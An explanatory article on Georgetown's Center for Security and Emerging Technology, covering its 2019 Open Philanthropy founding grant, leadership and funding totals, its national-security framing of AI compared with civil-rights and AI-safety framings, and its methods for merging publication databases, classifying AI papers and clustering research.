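# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and its national-security framing of AI

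## What CSET is and what a reader needs to know first

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. It studies how artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security. Its staff write reports, build public data tools, translate Chinese documents into English, brief officials and testify before Congress. Georgetown opened the center in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and CSET became one of the largest AI policy groups in the world. It matters because the officials who decide on chip exports, military AI or visas for engineers often have little time and few technical staff, and CSET gives them evidence they can use.

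The center has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, according to CSET's *Who We Are*, and its translators also take requests from outsiders. Much of its effort goes into getting findings to the right people. In 2025, CSET researchers published a study of nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related goods and services by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Wall Street Journal covered it as an exclusive, and the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote at a conference about it. The study then informed congressional oversight of chip exports, according to CSET's own *Annual Report 2025* (2026), though outsiders can rarely confirm this kind of influence.

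### Directors, teams and size

Jason Matheny, the founding director, had previously run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He left in early 2021 for the White House, where, FedScoop reported, he held three posts at once, all concerned with technology and national security. Dewey Murdick, CSET's head of data science and a former deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, became interim director and led the center until 2025. Helen Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and permanent director in June 2026. She had helped found CSET and, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), had led its multimillion-dollar program of technical research grants. Many people outside Washington know her as one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove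 Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

CSET's *Our Team* lists 56 people, of whom 49 are resident staff and the rest are non-resident fellows or affiliates. The staff has hardly grown in five years, since CSET counted more than 50 full-time staff in a 2021 statement, along with more than 120 reports. Researchers do the analysis, data scientists and engineers work with all of them, and the remaining staff handle operations and external affairs. The annual report for 2025 describes seven teams.

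| Team | Subject | Example of work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Military uses of AI in the United States and China | The study of PLA contract awards |
| CyberAI | AI in hacking and cyber defense | Analysis of AI models that anyone can download |
| Biotech | Biological risks and biotechnology policy | A study tracing federally funded research to gains in health |
| Data | Datasets and public tools | New versions of a map of world science and a guide to the chip supply chain |
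| Governance | Laws and international rules for AI | A comparison of US, EU and Chinese approaches |
| Workforce | Supply of and demand for technical workers | PATHWISE, a tool showing where AI and cyber talent trains and where employers want it |
| Peer Watch | Chinese technology transfer and long-range AI plans | Reports on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work |

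In 2025 CSET began recruiting for an eighth team, which will study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead*, the team's subjects include Chinese frontier projects, AI agents, the prospects of "superintelligence" and why experts disagree about all of these. Until then, the CyberAI team and the grants program had handled most of this work. In autumn 2026 CSET was still looking for someone to lead the new team, and also for a head of its research on national security applications.

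CSET takes no institutional position on contested questions. In an interview that CSET published on her appointment, Toner said the center has no "house view" and that researchers can differ "even on hot-button issues". The recommendations in a CSET report are therefore its authors' own, although newspapers and congressional staff commonly attribute them to the center.

### What a Washington think tank does

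A think tank does research to inform government decisions. Its analysts pick a question that officials will soon face, gather the available evidence, write it up for non-specialists and present it in person to the people concerned. It has no power of its own, so its influence depends on being believed. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny described the need for such research when he was a government officer. He had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against, usually with less data than he wanted, because time was short or the right experts were out of reach.

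A lobbyist works for a client and asks for a particular vote or rule. CSET's analysts also recommend policies, sometimes very specific ones, but no client instructs them, and US tax law limits how much a charity such as Georgetown can lobby. The difference is one of degree, since think tanks need donors and donors have interests. Murdick argued in 2021 that long-term funding had freed CSET's researchers to choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Think tanks that depend on short-term contracts have less of that freedom.

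CSET is also part of a university but doesn't work like a university department. Professors teach, choose their own subjects, and write mainly for other scholars, in journals that may take a year or more to accept an article. At CSET, research leads plan a portfolio of projects for their teams, and the analysts under them build datasets, attend Washington briefings and help draft papers for policymakers. CSET's *Research Analysts* lists the analysts' pay as $72,000 to $80,000 a year. This process is faster than journal publishing, but many of the reports never go through the anonymous peer review that journals rely on.

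A government laboratory such as Los Alamos is even less like CSET. Its scientists build and test technology with public money and under government direction, and many work with classified information. CSET relies mainly on public and commercial sources, so it can publish its findings and others can check them. However, its analysts may miss facts that an intelligence officer already has.

### Three ways of framing AI policy

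CSET studies AI as a matter of national security, which means treating it first as something that affects the power and safety of states. It writes for officials who work on defense, intelligence and trade. In 2019, Matheny began by asking where the United States stood against other countries in AI capability, workforce, data and hardware, and what AI-enabled weapons its competitors might field. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, described the underlying idea more broadly in an October 2026 podcast. Great powers once rested on territory, armies, oil and steel, and nations now also compete for control of data, knowledge and algorithms, according to the summary in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026).

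Other people approach AI policy as consumer protection or civil rights. They start from a person, such as a borrower, tenant, defendant or worker, who has been wronged by a product or an automated decision, and they look to regulators, courts and legislatures for help. Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law & Policy also takes this approach. Its *Georgetown launches new $55 million Center on Security & Emerging Technology* (2019) gives the institute's mission as advancing "justice, inclusion, and accountability".

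A third group, the AI safety community, consists of researchers, funders and organizations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause very large numbers of deaths or leave humans unable to control the systems they have built. They think the danger may lie in the technology itself, whichever country owns it.

A single case makes the differences easier to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own). DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

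A consumer lawyer would want to know what DeepSeek does with the messages people type into its app. Italy's data protection authority ordered the app blocked over this issue within days of the release. The lawyer would also ask whether a bank that uses R1 to sort loan applications treats equally qualified applicants alike, and whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal. These questions are the same for an American model, except for where the data goes.

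To a security analyst, the developer's nationality matters most. The analyst wants to know how far R1 trails the best American models, whether the gap is closing, which chips DeepSeek trained it on, and how the company got them. The analyst also asks whether the PLA could use it and what happens if American firms and allied governments come to depend on Chinese models because they are free. CSET's teams took up several of these questions in 2025, and two of its China specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, raised an issue that few others were raising. They argued in The Diplomat that the shock of DeepSeek had led Westerners to assume that large statistical models were China's only path to artificial general intelligence, when Chinese researchers were seriously pursuing several others.

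Someone worried about catastrophe would test whether R1, or a stronger successor, could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. They would ask how easily users can remove its safeguards, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. They would also worry that DeepSeek's rivals may cut safety testing short to keep up.

The same fact can thus count for or against a policy. Public weights help a civil rights auditor, who can examine the model without the company's permission, but they alarm a safety researcher. A security analyst may see them as helping American startups or as increasing Chinese influence. Advocates of each approach do meet. At a September 2026 event on China policy in Washington, Hendrix moderated a panel with speakers from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns on the social effects of AI companies' power, Oxford's AI Governance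 Initiative, and defense think tanks (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

CSET's work overlaps with other approaches to AI. Matheny said in 2019 that people should worry less about how powerful AI systems were than about how "brittle and fragile" they were, and he wanted the center to study how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation. The safety community has similar fears about accidents. The civil rights approach has had less influence on CSET, whose researchers tend to discuss its subjects in terms of innovation and national security. In 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state regulation of AI, three of them opposed it in The Hill. State consumer and civil rights laws were among the things at stake, but the researchers argued that the moratorium would stifle American innovation and even endanger national security.

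### Compute, export controls and China's 2017 plan

CSET's writing on China relies on two technical terms. The first is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips working for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes more. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, so a government can hope to count them and control where they go. AI also needs data and skilled people, but these are harder to control because data can cross a border in seconds and people can change employers.

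The means of doing so is export controls, which are rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government license. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers them for civilian products that also have military uses, and it can apply them to some goods made in other countries with American technology. Governments long used them mainly to keep weapons and their components from adversaries. The American chip controls of October 2022 applied them to the computing power used for AI.

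Washington's concern about Chinese AI had become urgent five years before that. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan. It called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The plan also called for military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and vice versa. This troubled American defense officials because so much of AI is general-purpose. Software that sorts holiday photographs is similar to software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, so a lead in civilian AI might become a lead in military AI.

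The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2018 ranked competition with China and Russia above terrorism, and later that year Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served. But American officials could learn little about what Chinese laboratories could do from the Chinese plan, which was a list of aims. The evidence was scattered across scientific papers, company records and government notices, much of it in Chinese. Matheny said CSET started with AI because demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than the supply.

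### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

The money to fill that gap came from outside the defense world. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Many early adherents gave to global health charities, and part of the movement now prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Members often choose careers by the same reasoning, and policy research is one option they consider. For example, *Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow, Frontier AI*, a 2025 listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, advertised a CSET post under both "AI safety & policy" and "International security & cooperation".

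Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder with roots in this movement. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna (Anderson, 2019, *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*). It also funds work on malaria, farm animal welfare and pandemics. Its grants database lists *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". So CSET's founding donor approached AI mainly as a catastrophic risk, and it funded a center that would write for national security officials.

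## Founding the center: the 2019 grant and the reasons given for it

Open Philanthropy awarded the founding grant in January 2019, and Georgetown announced it on February 28 (Muehlhauser, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, 2019). Luke Muehlhauser had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and later led its work on AI governance. The grant was for $55 million over five years. It was the funder's largest up to that time, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy also supports.

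The plan seemed too big to some people. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner recalled that they asked, "A whole organization? Like, four people?" when they heard that the founders wanted an organization for emerging technology and national security.

### Why a funder worried about catastrophe paid for security advice

Open Philanthropy set out its reasons on a public page, which CSET staff reviewed before it appeared. The funder expected AI to benefit society overall, but it saw risks from deliberate misuse and unintended consequences. It thought that if research kept moving quickly, governments would face more calls to act, through spending or regulation. Those decisions could do great good or great harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to make sure that the officials who would eventually decide had good information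 and good advisers, rather than campaigning for a particular policy.

It also took a view of what those officials were likely to get wrong from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington. Danzig accepted that the American military has strong reasons to want better technology than any adversary. The usual justification is deterrence, since an enemy that expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence only discourages deliberate harm, so it does not prevent accidents.

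Danzig added that a technological lead brings dangers of its own. When one country invents a technology, others almost always acquire it soon after, and they may have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. As more countries use it, the number of complicated systems that can interact grows. Danzig concluded that progress toward superiority would probably raise the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody could reliably estimate. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop", the remedy officials mention most often, offered little protection and would offer less over time.

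He therefore recommended that the armed forces shift some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for mistakes, and design systems that fail less badly and recover faster. He also recommended that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or computer virus that escapes in one country can do damage in another.

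Open Philanthropy drew on Danzig's distinction between accidents and "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that no single part of it has. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent effect of the way countries had adapted to new technology. Toner gave Wiblin and Harris a version of this idea in which, once one army began boarding trains for the front, its neighbors had to mobilize too, and the process became hard to stop. She said she had not checked whether historians accept that account. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought accidents and emergent effects of this kind were among the most important risks from advanced AI, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

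Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Danzig's report, so the report was not an independent source for this argument. The funder disclosed on the CSET page that it had supported outreach about the report, but its support had begun earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's record, a $260,000 grant in August 2017 let Danzig revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches. Helen Toner, a staff member, investigated that grant. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a second grant, of $400,352, in September 2018. Open Philanthropy found an argument it agreed with, paid to spread it among officials, and then cited it as a reason to create CSET, but it didn't buy the thesis, since the draft came before the money.

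The last reason for the grant was Open Philanthropy's "hits-based" approach to giving, which accepts that many grants will achieve little if a few might achieve a great deal. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, gives an example. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that wrote a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for its authors to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser didn't suggest that AI policy would follow the same course, but CSET would adopt a similar method, in which experts write a report and then explain it in person to the people who can act on it.

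CSET's proposed work did not fully match the problem in this argument, though. Open Philanthropy's three goals for the center were to assess technology around the world, especially in countries that interest American policymakers; to write reports and briefings with practical options; and to prepare people for policy jobs. None of these goals was about accidents or arms races, and a center could meet all three while helping the United States pursue the superiority that Danzig had warned about. Open Philanthropy was relying on the people who would run CSET to keep those risks in mind.

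### A university host

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET got started, when many similar ideas never do, because officials wanted to understand AI, Matheny was available to lead the center, and Georgetown was willing to host it. The founders chose Georgetown over several other universities in the national top 25, according to Georgetown's launch announcement.

Georgetown's main benefit to the new center was a reputation it hadn't had time to earn. Officials already knew the School of Foreign Service and its security experts, and many of the school's graduates worked in government. Toner said the university's name also reassured recruits who were taking a risk on an organization that was "still figuring out what we're doing". The location helped too, because Matheny wanted to deal with lawmakers directly and the center's offices were to be by Georgetown's law school, next to the Capitol.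 The university also supplied cheap and capable labor. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that more than 70 student research assistants had worked on CSET reports by the time of the 2021 grant.

In return, the founders gave up some freedom. Georgetown was the legal recipient of the grants and had to agree to their terms, whereas a freestanding institute could have signed for itself. The university also had its own view of the center's purpose. Its launch announcement called the ethical implications of new technology in international security a "key focus" and placed CSET within a wider university initiative on technology and society. Open Philanthropy's case for the grant barely mentioned ethics in that sense. Even as part of Georgetown, CSET depended on outside organizations for its funding.

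### Long-term general funding

CSET began with five years of funding for the center as a whole, rather than the short-term contracts many think tanks rely on. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that most of its work would be months-long projects chosen by the researchers themselves, along with some quick answers to questions from agencies.

Toner gave the supply of AI experts as an example of what the extra time allowed. Officials often asked how the United States and China compared. A researcher could find out where students and scientists were and how they moved between countries, then ask how immigration rules affected them, then identify the exact visa or green card conditions that Congress or an agency might change. She expected most of CSET's value to come from working out specific options that busy officials could adopt, rather than from brilliant new ideas.

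General funding also let the center change direction, which would have been much harder if a donor had paid for a list of AI reports. CSET had considered starting with biotechnology, but its founders thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already doing excellent work in that field. They planned to work only on AI for two years and then reconsider, in case it lost its importance to policy as blockchain had. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were possible later subjects.

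The arrangement left CSET reliant on Open Philanthropy, which provided almost all of its money between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The center later had to address this reliance in its policies on independence. Open Philanthropy also took a risk, because it could not order particular results. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the arrangement depended on Open Philanthropy trusting the center to pursue the mission written into the grant agreement.

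Unlike contractors, researchers with general funding have no client who wants the report, and they can easily spend a year on something that nobody needs. CSET guarded against this by choosing many of its topics from conversations with officials. In the middle of 2019, Toner said, those officials were asking largely about competition between the United States and China, so much of the center's early work was about that. This kept the research useful, but it also meant that the people whose priorities Open Philanthropy hoped to broaden were helping to set the agenda.

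### A director from IARPA and a team from government

Leaders in defense, intelligence and policy told Open Philanthropy in confidential conversations that they considered Matheny credible and well informed. Besides running IARPA, he had co-chaired the task force behind the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. Open Philanthropy also valued his work outside security, which included years in global health and co-founding New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research into growing meat from cells. It took this work as a sign that Matheny shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and it believed that nobody else combined these qualities to the same degree.

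Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told Toner in late 2025 that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He said funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. The published case for the grant doesn't support the part about China, since it never names the country as a danger and expresses at least as much concern about American overconfidence. But the funder agrees with Schneider that Matheny was important.

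The rest of the first team brought skills that matched the work CSET planned:

- **Data:** Dewey Murdick had led science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, after working at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.
- **China:** William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material.
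- **Cybersecurity:** Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cyber conflict between states. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon.
- **Law:** Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.
- **Strategy:** Toner had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

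These people knew how agencies make decisions and could get officials there to listen, a large advantage for a center whose reports would compete with hundreds of others. But a team with this background may share the assumptions of the agencies it came from, including the preoccupation with superiority that Danzig criticized. The team was also stronger on policy than on the technology. In July 2019 the center was still trying to hire a full-time expert in machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. Meanwhile, it asked two non-resident fellows at leading AI laboratories to check its work for mistakes.

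Hiring Toner as director of strategy tied the center closely to Open Philanthropy, which was both her former employer and the donor the center depended on. Her background helped with the problem of the missing goals, because she knew why Open Philanthropy cared about accidents and arms races. But an outsider could see it as a sign that the donor had placed one of its own people inside the center.

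### The risks the funder listed, and what became of them

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant along with its reasons for making it. It worried that CSET might give advice before there was anything useful to say, because nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well. The center might also bring on regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI and security. Open Philanthropy's other concerns were that CSET depended heavily on Matheny and that, like any new organization, it would run into problems nobody had predicted.

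In 2020, Open Philanthropy used simple arithmetic to show why useless advice and premature regulation are very different kinds of failure. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, with the chance of success still at 40%, the expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each one costs $50,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a donor who funds long shots can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing and far fewer that do harm. Advice that came too early would mostly waste the money, whereas harmful regulation would also reduce the expected benefit.

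The worry about early advice proved partly right. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals for AI policy with experienced people who shared his concerns. They agreed on very little and disagreed even about whether slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely. Two years of work by CSET had not settled such questions. But Muehlhauser also named the center's research on semiconductor supply chains among the work since 2015 that he had found especially informative. CSET had given concrete advice on chips, visas and technical standards without a theory of where AI was heading.

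It is harder to say whether regulation came too soon, because the funder changed its mind about when regulation would be welcome. In 2020 Muehlhauser did not know whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by favoring AI developers in countries with lower safety standards. Berger and Oehlsen were firmer in their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, writing that governments had many policy tools that they "can and should use right now" against the worst risks. They were still skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. The chip export controls of October 2022, the government action most closely associated with CSET's research, restricted what American firms could sell to China, not which AI models they could build at home. They were therefore not quite the kind of regulation the funder had feared in 2019.

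Matheny did leave, and served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that if he went, it "would need to reconsider" its support. In August 2021, five months after he started at the White House, it gave CSET another $38.92 million. In its short notice of the grant, Open Philanthropy did not mention Matheny or explain what it had reconsidered. Murdick, his successor, told The Hoya that the original money had been "basically a risk" and that the new grant was a "validation" of the center's results. Murdick was speaking as a grantee about his donor's decision, and Open Philanthropy never published a full assessment to compare with his account. Still, the choice of a broad founding team had clearly helped, since it gave CSET a replacement director who had been there from the start.

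### How the sums fit together

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's support in these years range from $97 million to more than $100 million, depending on how the same few grants are added up.

| Award | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55.00 million | Five years | Launching the center |
| January 2021 | $8.00 million | No period given | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | Three years | General support |
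| Biosecurity grant, following the August 2021 award | $3.33 million | Three years | Studying dual-use research in biology |
| **Total** | **$105.25 million** | | |

The January 2021 grant, made while Matheny was still director, supplemented the original funding. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* confirms the date and amount of the large award that followed. The biosecurity grant came from a different Open Philanthropy program and paid for a study of biological research that could be misused.

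In August 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million. No single award was that large, but the center almost certainly meant the August general support and the biosecurity grant, which total $42.25 million. CSET also said that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million. The four grants total $105.25 million, including the $8 million from January. If CSET didn't count that $8 million, the other three total $97.25 million, and it would have needed gifts from smaller donors, such as the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, to pass $100 million.

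The January supplement is easy to overlook. The Hoya counted the August award as CSET's third round of funding, but in the same article Murdick called it the second. The Washington Examiner reported that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. This equals the original $55 million plus the announced $42 million, so the newspaper probably left out the supplement too. Those years are when Open Philanthropy made the awards, but CSET expected the money to last through 2025. Spread over the seven years from 2019 through 2025, the full $105.25 million comes to about $15 million a year, compared with about $32 million if $97 million is divided by three.

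## Building datasets on research, investment and companies

CSET used part of its long-term funding to build its own datasets. Toner told ChinaTalk that its data science team is "unique in the think tank world". The team's first job was to find AI research papers, because officials wanted to know how much AI research each country produced. In 2019 nobody had a good way to do this, according to *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024). AI work appears in journals of medicine and engineering as well as computer science, and many researchers who do it never write the words "artificial intelligence".

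CSET merges several databases of publications, labels the papers that concern AI, and links each paper to countries, organizations and lines of research. The choices its staff make at each step can change the numbers, sometimes enough to change which country ranks first.

### Merging the databases

No single database covers all of science, so CSET merges several. It started with six, including the commercial Web of Science and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large collection of Chinese-language journals. The current version uses five: OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, the Lens, Papers with Code, and arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Together they supply more than 280 million articles, and software imports new records every week, according to the *Documentation* for the merged corpus from the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public website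 of datasets and interactive tools.

The same paper often appears in several databases, and counting each copy would inflate the totals. The software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as one paper if they share at least two of the following: the title, the abstract, the list of references, and the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. One of the four is enough if the year or the authors' last names also match. Suppose a team posts a preprint in 2023 and a conference publishes it in 2024 under a new DOI. The title and last names still match, so CSET counts one paper and dates it to 2023. Another test matches records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical.

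CSET's rules for matching records would wrongly merge two different pieces called "Editorial" from the same year, so it excludes from matching any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times. Its staff chose the rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had judged by hand.

The merged records still have large gaps. About half the articles have no abstract, 21% have no author, and CSET can't assign a country to 28% of the distinct organizations. In 2025 it dropped Web of Science to rely more on open sources. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this removed about 7% of the publications, though CSET checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

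The loss of Chinese sources reduced CSET's coverage unevenly. CSET's *Counting AI Research* (2022) explains that CSET included CNKI because it gave a broader view of Chinese research than mainly English databases could. CSET and many other organizations outside China have since lost access to such sources. The Observatory's Research Almanac, a dashboard of research statistics, now covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

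Losing access to CNKI may matter more than the language rule. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) searched the corpus for AI keywords while it still contained CNKI. Of the papers they found, 96% had English text and 26% had Chinese text, so at least 22% had both. An English-only rule would keep those bilingual papers, but any that only CNKI carried are now missing from the corpus. CSET's present figures probably understate China's output, and nobody outside China can easily measure by how much.

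### Deciding which papers count as AI

In early 2019 CSET's staff drew up a list of 100 search terms for finding AI papers, such as "machine learning" and "image processing", and later tested them on papers whose subject they already knew. The search found only 43% of the AI papers (its recall), and 76% of the papers it returned were about AI (its precision). The publisher Elsevier had tried a more elaborate search with 797 terms, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a common list.

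*Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) relies on researchers' own judgment to avoid the dispute over how to define AI. Researchers who post on arXiv choose subject labels for their papers, and editors review the choice. The CSET team counted a paper as AI if it carried any of six labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. Of about 1.06 million papers posted from 2010 through 2019, 107,380 qualified.

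They then gave the titles and abstracts of 80% of the papers to SciBERT, a language model that had already learned from scientific text, and trained it to predict whether a paper had one of the six labels. They used another 10% for adjustments and kept the last 10% for the test. The model reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is low if either one is low:

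F1 = 2 × (0.83 × 0.85) / (0.83 + 0.85) = 0.84

The keyword search scored 0.55 and the team's adaptation of Elsevier's method 0.59. CSET's keyword list did best on papers from 2019, the year its staff wrote it, and steadily worse on earlier ones, because the field's vocabulary had changed. A model trained on arXiv can adapt to such changes if it is retrained on new papers.

CSET has since done so with a newer model called SPECTER, which reached 89% precision and 87% recall on a test set of 234,353 papers, 37,136 of them about AI. At those rates the model would find about 32,300 of the AI papers, miss about 4,800, and wrongly label about 4,000 others as AI. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, the total count can be close to right even when thousands of papers are mislabeled.

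Schoeberl and his co-authors compared this classifier with three other methods on 72 million publications. The first was keyword search, and the second used "fields of study", which compares a paper's text with Wikipedia articles about each field. The third counted a paper as AI research if it belonged to a research cluster (a group of papers linked mainly by citations) that was mostly about AI. They also tested how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method recognized.

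| Method | AI papers found | Share with a Chinese organization | Conference papers recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% |

China's share varied by nine percentage points depending only on the method, while the American share stayed at 13% or 14%. Together, the four methods picked out about 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. The classifier looks like the best of them, but the comparison favors it because its training data included many of the conference papers. Some of its misses were defensible, such as a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online market, presented at a web conference.

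The classifier has weaknesses that these scores don't measure. arXiv mostly covers computer science, physics and mathematics, so the model was trained on few examples of AI in farming or medicine. Nobody had labeled the wider literature, so Dunham's team could not measure accuracy there and could only check whether the results looked sensible. In the *Journal of AI Research*, for example, the model for the "artificial intelligence" label classified 96% of the articles as AI.

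CSET uses other methods for narrower topics. To find papers on large language models or chips, it has Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each abstract in a sentence and then classify the summary. In tests, Aiken and colleagues measured 88% precision and 100% recall for language models, and 86% and 73% for chips. AI safety papers were harder to classify. CSET staff wrote their own definition of AI safety, which includes unwanted bias and explainability as well as value alignment, and any figure for the size of the field depends heavily on that definition. They labeled 2,806 papers by hand, and when colleagues relabeled 256 of them, the two sets of labels matched only 75% of the time.

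### Linking papers to countries and organizations

CSET assigns a paper to the country where its authors' organizations are, regardless of where the authors were born. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. If that person later moves to Beijing, only their new papers count for China.

This requires entity resolution, which means working out which names refer to the same organization. One author may write "Google", another "Google UK" and a third "AI Team - Google Research". Software could match these by comparing spellings, but that would fail on Toner's harder example, in which "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google. Software can also merge organizations that are separate. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang, and a program that treated them as one would assign some papers to the wrong country.

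CSET used to rely mostly on affiliations its data suppliers had cleaned. In 2025 it replaced them with its own system, which takes the raw text of each affiliation, produces a standard name, and links the organization to its entry in a public registry of research organizations, if it has one. The entry also supplies the country. Toner told ChinaTalk that the team had used language models for this in a "carefully designed and validated pipeline" and that the results were far better than earlier ones. The staff test when an expensive model is worth its price and when a lighter one can handle the volume. They used language models in a similar way to read the PLA's contract notices.

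The new system added more than 3.5 million links to countries and 3 million to organizations. It also corrected false links, which lowered some publication counts. The corpus still lists parts of a company, such as Google Research and Google Cloud Services, separately from the parent, so anyone who wants a total for Google has to add them up.

### Research clusters and the Map of Science

Labels such as "AI" or "robotics" are too broad to show an official whether work on drone swarms, for example, is growing. CSET therefore also sorts the whole corpus into research clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the clusters describes nearly 92,000 of them, most with hundreds of papers.

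The method begins with a network in which each paper is a point. Two papers are linked if one cites the other or, since an update in 2025, if their titles and abstracts are similar. The Leiden algorithm then searches for the grouping of papers with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. If 70% of links were inside groups and chance would put 10% there, modularity would be 0.6.

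The search has a random element, so two runs can put the same paper in different groups. CSET ran it five times and discarded the citation link between any two papers that landed in the same group in fewer than three runs. It also set aside recent papers and those with few connections. After a final run, it broke up groups with fewer than 50 papers and moved each leftover paper to the cluster it had the strongest links to. A language model now writes a title and a one-sentence summary for each cluster, and a second prompt checks the wording.

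The Map of Science displays clusters of research papers, usually with related clusters close together. Users can filter it by subject, country or growth. CSET also forecasts which clusters will grow by at least 8% a year for three years, or about 26% in total, and currently expects about 5% of them to do so. It bases the forecast on factors such as how recent a cluster's papers are and how fast the cluster has grown.

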